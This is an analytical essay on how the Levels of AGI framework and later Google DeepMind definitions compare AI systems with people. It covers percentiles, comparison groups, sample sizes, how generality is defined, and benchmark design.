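*The Relativity of AGI* includes the objection that people differ too widely for "human-level" to be a clear standard. Restricting the group to skilled adults only partly answers this, because someone still has to decide who is skilled. Even the bar exam, which has a pass mark, left four groups to choose from, and most skills have no licence or pass mark. Morris and colleagues count anyone literate and fluent as a skilled writer of English, but an editor might count only people who write for a living, whose median would be much higher. A wider group makes a high tier easier to reach, so companies and sceptics can each choose the group that gives the tier they want.

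The best reply is that the choice of comparison group does little harm if everyone can see it. Anyone with GPT-4's raw score and Martínez's conversion table can look up whichever percentile they care about. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI systems on chemical and biological tasks, developers who publish a human baseline (the scores of a defined group of people on the same test) should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited. On this view, an "Expert" rating is incomplete without such details about the comparison group.

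Another option is to compare AI with the same group of people on every task. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Using a single group makes recruitment easier and avoids an argument over whom to choose for each task. But on a specialised task most of the group will score close to zero, so any system with a little skill will outrank nearly all of them, like the system that beat 94% of adults. It seems right to use a single group for abilities that everyone has to some degree, such as memory and attention, and skilled adults for the tasks of an occupation.

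### Ranks and the size of a gap

A percentile measures the share of people a system beats, but not by how much. Among people who passed the bar exam, raising a score from 290 to 300 moves it from the 31st percentile to the 48th, while raising it from 360 to 370 moves it only from the 97th to the 99th. A model that gained ten points with every release would therefore seem to improve quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the top.

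The distance between tiers also varies by task. If practitioners of a task all perform about equally well, a slight improvement could move a system from Competent to Exceptional. The same move in research mathematics would require a very large improvement. Two systems that have each moved up one tier may therefore have improved by very different amounts.

Percentile ranks have no units, so essay writing and chess can share a scale. They also show employers and governments how many of the people now doing a job a system could outperform. But they don't show how bad the system's mistakes are, which an employer will also want to know. Publishing the raw scores next to the tier would fix much of the problem.

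In theory, the Legg-Hutter score places every system on a continuum and so measures how far apart any two are. It defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. But nobody can calculate it exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, uses it only to ground its informal definitions.

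Tied scores also make it hard to assign a tier. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark on the Advanced Placement exam in biology, a test for US secondary-school students, but *GPT-4 Technical Report* counts this as the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get the same mark. By that count, even a flawless system could not reach Expert on that exam. If ties count as half a win, which is another common convention, the same mark becomes the 92.5th percentile and clears the Expert threshold. Morris and colleagues don't say how to treat ties. The practical remedy is a harder test, since a test can only show that a system is Exceptional if fewer than 1% of skilled people get full marks on it.

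### Tasks without an agreed score

Ranking a system on a task requires some way to tell better work from worse. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but poems, legal arguments and business plans do not.

A modest grading error can greatly change GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam essays. Official graders train for the work, follow a detailed rubric and first mark a blind set of 30 essays to check that they agree. The researchers who tested GPT-4 were lawyers, but Martínez found no sign that they had used a rubric or trained as bar graders. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good answers" that Maryland publishes, whose marks are unknown. They did send blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score was 9 points lower on a 200-point scale, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among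 first-time takers, and from the 15th to below the 5th among people who passed.

A percentile requires only a ranking. Judges who can't put a number on a poem may still be able to say which of two is better, and enough blind comparisons produce a ranking. This works as long as skilled judges mostly agree. If they don't, it is more honest to leave the task unrated than to derive a percentile from their average.

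Even a test with an agreed score can be a poor way to compare AI systems with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that standardising a test for people makes the procedure repeatable, but doesn't guarantee that the test measures the same ability in an AI system. For example, people take the bar exam closed-book, but GPT-4 in effect took it with the books open, because it had trained on an enormous amount of text. Martínez also doubts that the exam is a good sign of legal competence even in people, since practising lawyers don't spend their time answering multiple-choice questions. The principle of ecological validity recommends testing systems on the work itself, which avoids the problem.

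### Tools

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, you would compare it with a person driving a modern car with safety aids, because that is what the self-driving car would replace.

If all translators use the same translation program and correct its output, the program alone ranks near the bottom of the profession, because any translator could at least hand in its unedited text. Improving the program won't raise its rank until the translators have nothing left to add, because they will use the new version too. Tested against translators who work unaided, the same program might be Expert. Both results are correct, but the first measures whether translators still contribute anything, and the second measures what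 the program can do.

Genewein and colleagues describe the general problem as a moving target, because people become more capable as their technology and education improve. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

Recent human baselines deal with this through explicit rules. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, allowed its human participants pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but banned search engines and chatbots. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with researchers at planning experiments, gave both sides the same AI model to write their code, but did not let the researchers use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This removes differences in programming ability and leaves only the skill under test. Such rules become dated, however, and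 few professionals now work without search engines.

### How many people a percentile needs

Placing a system in the high tiers requires comparing it with a large sample of people. If you pick 100 skilled adults at random to represent their profession, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1% is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

If the system beats all 100, that is still not enough to call it Exceptional. A system that outscores a share *q* of all skilled adults will beat *n* randomly chosen ones with probability *q* to the power of *n*. A system at the 97th percentile would therefore beat all 100 about 5% of the time. To be reasonably sure that a system really is above a tier's threshold, you need enough people that a system below it would have less than a 5% chance of beating them all. The minimum numbers are:

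- 5 people for Competent
- 29 people for Expert
- 299 people for Exceptional

These figures assume random sampling and a system that beats every participant. If it loses to one, the number needed for Exceptional rises to 473. The figures are also for a single task. Rating a general system Exceptional on 100 tasks, each with its own skilled group, would take nearly 30,000 participants.

Current expert baselines are much smaller than this. *TasteVal* recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The better of two people picked at random from a group is, on average, at the 67th percentile of that group. These 24 were probably stronger than researchers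 in general, so the bar may be higher than that by an unknown amount. *AwarenessBench* used three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Beating all 12 members of a group would be good evidence that a system is above roughly the 78th percentile of similar people, which is Competent but not Expert.

*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, shows why the problem is hard to avoid. About three quarters of its human participants had doctorates, and it matched each person to questions in their own area, as the skilled-adult rule calls for. But around half of the participants were biologists, a third were chemists and the rest were physicists, and matching by subfield divides them further. Defining the skill more carefully leaves fewer people to compare the system with.

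*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that small samples make baselines noisy and recommends power calculations, which estimate in advance how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. For the lower tiers, five people are enough in the best case to show that a system is Competent, and a few dozen can show that it is Expert. None of these baselines was designed to locate a 99th percentile, so their size is not a flaw.

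The practical way to measure Exceptional performance is to use existing rankings. Chess federations, national examinations and programming contests hold scores for many thousands of people, so a tester can look up the 99th percentile. For other skills, a tester could fit a curve to a small sample and read off the top 1%, as Martínez did for the bar exam. But a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, where there are few people to check it against, so measuring Exceptional performance in these skills is close to guesswork.

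### Outperforming everyone

No sample can confirm that a system outperforms 100% of humans. However many people it beats, someone outside the sample might do better.

In some fields the best people are well known, and a system can be compared with them directly. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold Superhuman because it outperforms the world's top scientists. Such a comparison is convincing where competition has identified the best people, but much less so in teaching or diplomacy, where nobody has ranked the world's practitioners. A workable version of the tier would require only that no known person does better, a claim that a single counterexample could overturn. Since an ASI must be Superhuman over a wide range of tasks, most of which have no recognized best performer, any claim to have built one would probably rest on this weaker version.

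Morris and colleagues also count tasks that no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. Any success at such a task is Superhuman by definition, since every human fails. A decoder that recovered one word in ten from a person's brain signals would outperform 100% of humans and still be nearly useless. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, however, can never be Superhuman, because plenty of adults never lose either. The tier is therefore useful only for tasks that some people can do and nobody has perfected.

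### Later definitions from Google DeepMind

Since 2023, people at Google DeepMind have described AGI in several other ways, most of which omit the comparison with skilled adults. In its approach to AGI safety, published in April 2025, the company described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (Google, 2025). This is nearly the same as the loose definition that *Levels of AGI* started from, and it doesn't specify a percentile or which humans to compare against.

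Legg, one of the framework's co-authors, offered a more developed alternative in an interview with Hannah Fry, which Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) published in December 2025. He described a scale with three stages:

- **Minimal AGI** is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do.
- **Full AGI** covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies.
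- **ASI** goes beyond human cognitive abilities.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI arrives. He had already predicted AGI around 2028 in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. It is hard to tell whether he has kept the same forecast or is now predicting a less demanding milestone, because the older prediction was for "AGI" and the newer one is for "minimal AGI".

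The standard for minimal AGI is the typical person instead of skilled adults. This makes little difference for a common skill, such as writing a clear letter, but it removes the requirement for a rare one, such as reading circuit diagrams, because most people don't have that skill. In this respect, minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI.

In another respect, Legg's minimal AGI is harder to reach than Competent AGI, which requires the 50th percentile on *most* tasks. Legg proposes a test in which a system must pass *all* the typical human tasks, after which teams of people with full access to its inner workings search for weaknesses. If they find none after months, the system counts as an AGI. At the time of the interview, he described AI systems as superhuman in language and general knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and learning over time. Such a system could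 be Competent at many skilled tasks and still not be a minimal AGI.

Legg's test avoids the sampling problem because testers need only a list of things ordinary people can do, not a ranking of the population. Its results depend on the testers' skill and patience in searching for weaknesses. Full AGI also has no percentile. Its standard is the achievements of exceptional people in many fields, which is higher than Exceptional AGI in some respects and difficult to test, since testers can't expect a new scientific theory on demand.

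*From AGI to ASI* appeared in June 2026, and its fourteen authors include Legg and Dafoe, who both worked on *Levels of AGI*. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, roughly as intelligent as a single person, and they equate this with Competent AGI. But the two match only for skills that nearly everyone has. Of the 1,000 adults in the example above, the median person can't read circuit diagrams at all. A system that matched this person would be Emerging at the task, while a Competent one would have to outscore half of the 100 who can read them.

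Genewein and colleagues change the top of the scale more radically. In the 2023 framework, an ASI outperforms every individual human at a wide range of tasks, but they require it to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably beat them and do the work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For tasks where a large group doesn't help, the comparison is with the best individual or a group of the ideal size.

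The 2010 limit keeps the standard from shifting, because it stops the hypothetical experts from building their own ASI. The time requirement adds speed as a criterion, which the 2023 tiers leave out. Comparing the system with a larger group also closes a gap in the 2023 definition. A system slightly better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law would be an ASI on the 2023 scale, though a university might still outperform it.

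Nobody can run this comparison, though, because no one could assemble such a group, let alone make it forget everything people have learned since 2010. A tester could instead ask whether a system could achieve more in one year than a research field did between 2010 and 2020, but the system would have to start without any knowledge of what the field discovered after 2010.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which an ASI performs as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. They decided against it, partly because people could wrongly conclude from it that humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system toward things they find worthwhile.

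| Term | Compared with | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Adults who have each skill | At least the 50th percentile on most tasks |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The typical person | All the cognitive tasks that most people do |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Median level on most cognitive tasks |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The whole range of human cognition | Includes exceptional achievements |
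| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every individual | Better than all of them at a wide range of tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Better and faster on virtually all tasks |

The new definitions also have no settled name for the middle of the 2023 scale. Genewein and colleagues write that a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but doesn't surpass them, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. On the 2023 scale, that system is an Expert AGI, two levels below superintelligence.

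## Narrow and general: how breadth is defined

A percentile rates a system on a single task. To call a system an Expert AGI, someone has to combine its results on many tasks into one rating, and this is the job of the framework's second dimension, generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Their matrix reduces this range to two values:

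- **Narrow**: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks
- **General**: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills

Breadth is defined relative to a target performance level, so the same program can be General at a low tier and Narrow at a higher one. Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 to be Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics. The models therefore appear in the matrix twice, as Competent Narrow AI for those few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall.

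This double entry is easy to misread. The original text classifies current systems as Emerging AGI, but Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the framework placed them at "Competent" narrow AI and denied them any level of genuine AGI.

The General column combines the range of tasks a system can do with its ability to learn new ones, two ideas that other definitions often separate. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on the number of tasks a system can do from those based on whether it can learn any intellectual task a human can. It argues that a system with a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting a task-counting definition and still lack what people meant by general intelligence.

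A program could send each request to a chess engine, a translator, a tax calculator or one of several thousand other specialised tools. Morris and colleagues can't object to how it works, because their first principle counts only what a system can do. Their learning requirement would exclude it, because it could do nothing with a task that none of its tools covers. But they leave open whether a system must pass the metacognitive tasks. If it need not, the program becomes an AGI once it has enough good tools.

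### How many tasks are "most"

A system's General rating is the performance level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them.

Morris and colleagues do not settle what "most" means. They write that, for practical purposes, a system that passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark at some tier can be assumed to have that tier's generality, which suggests that over half is enough. They then hesitate to name a figure, mention 90% as an example of a possible rule, and expect the answer to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%. In the same paragraph, they write that a tester can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Read literally, this means a few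 such failures would rule a system out, however many other tasks it passed.

These statements are compatible if a system must pass all the ordinary tasks but may fail some unusual ones. Morris and colleagues come close to this when they say that, after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. They defend requiring less than 100% by arguing that people's abilities are uneven too, yet people still count as generally intelligent.

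That interpretation doesn't help with rare skills. Most people can't read circuit diagrams, so a system that also can't read them hasn't failed at something people typically do. For tasks like this, only the percentage matters, and Morris and colleagues call the right percentage an open research question.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system's percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 95, 92, 80, 70, 60, 55, 40, 20 and 5. The system reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks, and its average percentile is 61.6. It is Competent if it must reach the 50th percentile on a majority of tasks or on average. It is only Emerging if it must do so on 90% or all of the tasks, because its ninth-best result is at the 20th percentile.

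Suppose the examiners split each of the three failed tasks into three. A spatial task might become reading a map, rotating a shape and packing a box. If the system does as badly on each part as it did on the whole, it passes 7 of 16 tasks, which is no longer a majority, and its average falls to 46.6. If the examiners instead split each of the seven passed tasks into four, and the system does as well on each part, it passes 28 of 31 tasks, just over 90%, and meets the strict rule that it failed before.

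| Rule for Competent | Original 10 tasks | Failed tasks split (16) | Passed tasks split (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of tasks | Competent (7 of 10) | Emerging (7 of 16) | Competent (28 of 31) |
| Average percentile | Competent (61.6) | Emerging (46.6) | Competent (73.2) |
| 90% of tasks | Emerging | Emerging | Competent |
| Every task | Emerging | Emerging | Emerging |

The system is the same in every column, so the choice of task list decides the rating. Only the rule that a system must pass every task is unaffected by splitting a task into several, because the lowest score stays the lowest however often it appears. But that rule is the most sensitive to added tasks, since one obscure task can lower any system's rating.

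*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an arithmetic mean also hides how unbalanced current systems are, and proposes a family of measures that differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For the original ten scores, the geometric mean, which a single very low score pulls down sharply, is 47.9, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 27.2. The system is Emerging by either of these means but Competent by the ordinary average.

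Morris and colleagues count passes, so a 99th-percentile score on one task can't make up for a 5th-percentile score on another. But the count doesn't reflect how badly a system fails. If the system had scored at the 49th percentile on all three failed tasks, the count would still be seven out of ten, although the system would be far more useful.

Examiners could reduce the effect of splitting tasks by choosing a set of broad areas before testing and weighting them equally. Dividing a spatial task into three would then change nothing outside the spatial area. Morris and colleagues name suitable areas, including language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, but they don't say how to weight them. People would still disagree about which areas to use, but a dispute over seven or eight areas is easier to settle in public than one over several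 hundred tasks.

### Who draws up the list

The example is harmless if whoever draws up the list has no stake in the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, warns that someone who claims to have built an AGI may also choose the tasks, and can curate the benchmark to get the verdict they want. The paper directs this warning at definitions that require only superiority over humans on some set of tasks, not at the levels, which it rates highly for generality.

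That mark looks generous by the paper's own standard. To earn a high mark, a definition should either fix its areas in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing a system's scores without declaring a revision, or require the system to cope with conditions its makers didn't prepare it for. The framework has no fixed list of areas, so anyone applying the levels today has to write their own and can divide the tasks as finely or coarsely as suits them.

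As a safeguard, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. If testers can keep adding tasks, a company can't secure a rating by preparing for a fixed list. But rivals and sceptics could abuse the procedure by adding tasks they know a system will fail. The rules for admitting a task would therefore matter as much as the tasks themselves. They might, for example, require evidence that a certain number of people do the task and value the result.

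### Grading breadth more finely

Each of the two columns includes very different systems. AlphaGo, which plays one board game, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, are both Narrow. A fully self-driving car would also be Narrow, as would, presumably, an assistant that could do all of a law firm's work and nothing else.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, proposes five levels of generality as an alternative to the two-way split between narrow and general. The highest level is a "fully general AI system". Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which also produced the Levels of AGI framework. Generality is one of four properties in the scheme, along with autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter) and the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue. Each property has its own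 scale, and together they form an "agentic profile". The paper includes profiles of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and a Waymo self-driving car.

They explain the need for finer scales most fully when they discuss autonomy. Without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and overseeing others too lightly. The argument applies equally well to breadth. They also write that agents that combine generality with the ability to handle complex goals could take over human labour in some domains, so a regulator concerned about employment would want to distinguish the law-firm assistant from AlphaGo.

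Five levels of breadth would still need boundaries, and every boundary would depend on a task list. A simpler improvement is to report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each performance tier. The system in the worked example is Competent or better on 70% of its tasks, Expert or better on 30% and Exceptional on 10%. These shares keep the information about breadth that a two-value column loses, and nobody has to decide where a collection of tasks becomes a domain. Morris and colleagues similarly recommend that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, set out the mixture of performance levels. A law that needs a single trigger would still be easier to write with named levels.

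### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of tasks would matter less if abilities tended to go together, because different lists would then give similar results. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. In a typical set of tests, one statistical factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

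Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, one factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores.

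Part of this figure comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share also fell between generations, from 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes this second fall to specialisation, as laboratories moved from making models bigger to training them for code and giving them tools. Another possible cause is that average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Models that are all near the top of a test differ less, which tends to weaken correlations. With only seven models in each group, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

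The evidence for a second factor is weaker still. Among four models released after September 2024, the main factor's share on four benchmarks was only 64%, which might mean that skill at long chains of reasoning was becoming distinct from broad knowledge. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm this, and his statistical tests on the larger groups found only one significant factor.

He also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the general factor, which he reads as a trade-off in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. Arithmetic alone could produce much of this result. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so after it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer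 reports −0.24. The average is therefore not evidence of real trade-offs, though there may be some, because some individual pairs are much more strongly negative.

A strong shared factor means different lists will tend to rank the *models* in a similar order, but they may still give a model different levels, because a level compares it with people. Suppose every new model is a little better than the last on all ten tasks in the worked example. The scores would be strongly correlated, but each model could still beat nearly every skilled adult on one task and hardly any on another. Krakauer measures how far abilities vary together across models, while generality in the framework is the range of tasks that one system can do well enough. His five benchmarks also leave out social intelligence and the ability to learn new skills, both of which Morris and colleagues list.

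### Whether generality is the wrong target

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, reject general intelligence as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They first claim that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook other tasks because they can't do them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better.

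Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, disputed this argument in December 2025. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

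Both sides can be right, because they mean different ranges of tasks. The reply is convincing about all possible problems, but the framework's General column requires only a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues accept that people perform unevenly. Under that narrower meaning, the dispute is mostly about whether "general" is a good word. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and a goal modelled on people leaves out useful things that people can't do. The framework counts such tasks only at the Superhuman tier, because the tiers from Competent to Exceptional compare a system with adults skilled at the task.

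Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that broad superiority isn't feasible. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with limited energy will do better if it uses that energy on a few tasks, and that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each of them. They expect a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry to do worse at either job than a specialist.

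They apply this objection to Morris and colleagues in their table of failed definitions, but misreport them. They attribute to Morris and colleagues a definition of AGI as broad generality with high performance, in a sentence that doesn't appear in the September 2025 text. They reject this definition as infeasible because, they say, it requires exceeding human levels and values performance over adaptation. But a Competent AGI needs only to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and the General column explicitly includes learning new skills. They also credit Morris and colleagues with the definition from OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues criticise.

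The objection could still apply to an ASI, which must outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks. But the No Free Lunch theorem concerns every possible problem, and the tasks people care about are a small and highly structured subset. The argument from limited energy is more relevant, but it shows only that a specialised machine would beat a general one, whereas the framework compares systems with people. If a program can beat Carlsen without much computation, a general system could play far worse than the best chess engine and still be Superhuman. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. Under the principle that only capabilities count, such a system is as general as any other.

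They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to do useful tasks humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but they reject his advice to use humans as the benchmark. A measure of learning speed would fill a gap in the framework's learning requirement.

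A tester of SAI would still have to decide which new skills to time the system on, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Their definition is also broader than Competent AGI, since "any task humans can do" includes physical work and allows no exceptions. Their case for specialisation is more persuasive as advice about what to build, but a company that followed it and assembled specialised parts into one product would still need a way to describe the product's breadth.

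## How a system could be tested against the levels

There is no official test for the levels. Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark because they thought the task immensely complex and wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to contribute, but they described what one should contain. Researchers have since published more detailed ways to test for general intelligence, including one from Google DeepMind.

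### What the 2023 paper asks of a benchmark

Morris and colleagues want systems tested on a broad set of cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Psychologists already have tests for many of these abilities, but a test may not measure the same ability in a machine, so researchers would have to check each one first. Repeating a list of digits, for example, tests a person's memory, but a language model that still has the digits in its input only has to copy them.

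"Levels of AGI" goes into most detail on metacognition. Learning a new skill includes choosing a sensible way to learn it. Knowing when to ask for help depends on calibration, a system's ability to predict how well it will do on a task and judge afterwards how well it did. An examiner can check calibration by recording the system's confidence in each answer. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence will be right.

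HELM and BIG-bench, two large collections of tests for language models, could supply some of the tasks. Morris and colleagues would add open-ended and interactive tasks, in line with their principle of ecological validity. The rules on tool use may have to vary by task.

"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. This would make ratings hard to compare over time. If testers add harder tasks each year, a system rated Competent one year could drop to Emerging the next without having changed. Testers would therefore need to report which version of the benchmark they used for each rating.

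People disagree about whether a benchmark should cover dangerous abilities such as deception and persuasion. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them because most of these skills also have good uses, but would test them in an isolated environment. They also raise the danger that malicious developers could train on a public benchmark, which isolation would not prevent. Private questions would reduce that danger, but the many organisations that Morris and colleagues want to involve would then find the test harder to check.

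### Why failure is easier to show than success

A few failures at ordinary tasks are enough to show that a system has *not* reached a level, but passing any number of tasks doesn't prove that it has, because it might still fail one that nobody has tried. A system that passes most of the benchmark can therefore only be presumed to have reached the level, a presumption Morris and colleagues accept "for practical purposes".

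That presumption deserves more trust the harder testers have looked for weaknesses. Passing a thousand questions that resemble the training data is weak evidence. Legg later proposed that teams with full access to a system spend months searching it for weaknesses, which would give much stronger evidence.

Failures also need careful interpretation, because a system may fail when a prompt is badly worded, or solve a task on one attempt and not on the next. Morris and colleagues don't say how often it has to succeed to count as doing the task adequately. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark for this kind of inconsistency, with 544 elementary text and image questions across 20 basic abilities. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model answers such questions,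 and slight variations of them, correctly every time.

Google also invites the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. This is a good way to find failures, and it resembles the idea of a benchmark that keeps growing. But a model's score on questions chosen because models fail them is a poor measure of what share of ordinary tasks it can do. A test of "most tasks" needs questions that testers pick without first looking at how models answer them.

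### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, starts from the human mind instead of a list of jobs. Ryan Burnell and twelve co-authors drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- **Perception**: taking in images, sound and text
- **Generation**: producing text, speech, movements and actions on a computer
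- **Attention**: concentrating on what matters
- **Learning**: gaining knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction
- **Memory**: storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning**: drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition**: knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions**: planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking
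- **Problem solving**: finding solutions in particular fields
- **Social cognition**: interpreting social situations and responding appropriately

Problem solving and social cognition combine the other eight faculties. Burnell and his co-authors call the list a starting point and hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If they are right, testers could use a system's profile to decide where to look for the failures that rule out a level.

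Creativity is on the 2023 list of abilities to test but isn't one of the ten faculties, because researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* covers parts of it under flexible thinking, knowledge and problem solving. Speed is also left out, because it depends partly on hardware. So are propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how often it takes risks. Burnell and his co-authors want examiners to measure speed and propensities separately.

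Testing has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, range from easy to very hard for people, and come in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Ideally, the questions should stay private, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Examiners then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and present the ten results as a profile.

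Burnell and his co-authors do not combine the ten results into one score. They illustrate the profile with hypothetical systems. One that falls below the median person on any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. One that is above the median on all ten will probably do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want to investigate it further, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. (The caption to their illustration describes this last system as beating the best person in the sample. A footnote calls that a somewhat stronger test, and warns that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty of a maximum.)

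They want examiners to state how uncertain each result is, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar to one another. The tasks may also fail to measure the intended faculty, for instance because the system saw the answers in training. Finally, the system's answers can vary widely between attempts, especially on long tasks. Repeating a test many times reduces the uncertainty from this variation, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

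The system being tested includes its built-in tools as well as the model, which makes it harder to test a single faculty. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events test how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and his co-authors want examiners to consider this problem for each test and, at the very least, to give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but a test taken with a search engine still doesn't measure memory.

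### A different comparison group

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for a demographically representative human sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. Burnell and his co-authors want to include a wide range of people, but they set a minimum level of schooling because real-world tasks depend on knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through education. The company's announcement of the paper describes the sample as representative of adults and does not mention schooling.

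The 50th percentile on a profile is the median of a group of people who finished school, not of adults who have the skill being tested.

For abilities that nearly everyone has, the schooling requirement makes the standard a little higher than it would be if the sample included all adults. If 80% of adults had finished secondary school, and all of them outscored the rest, the sample's median would be at the 60th percentile of all adults.

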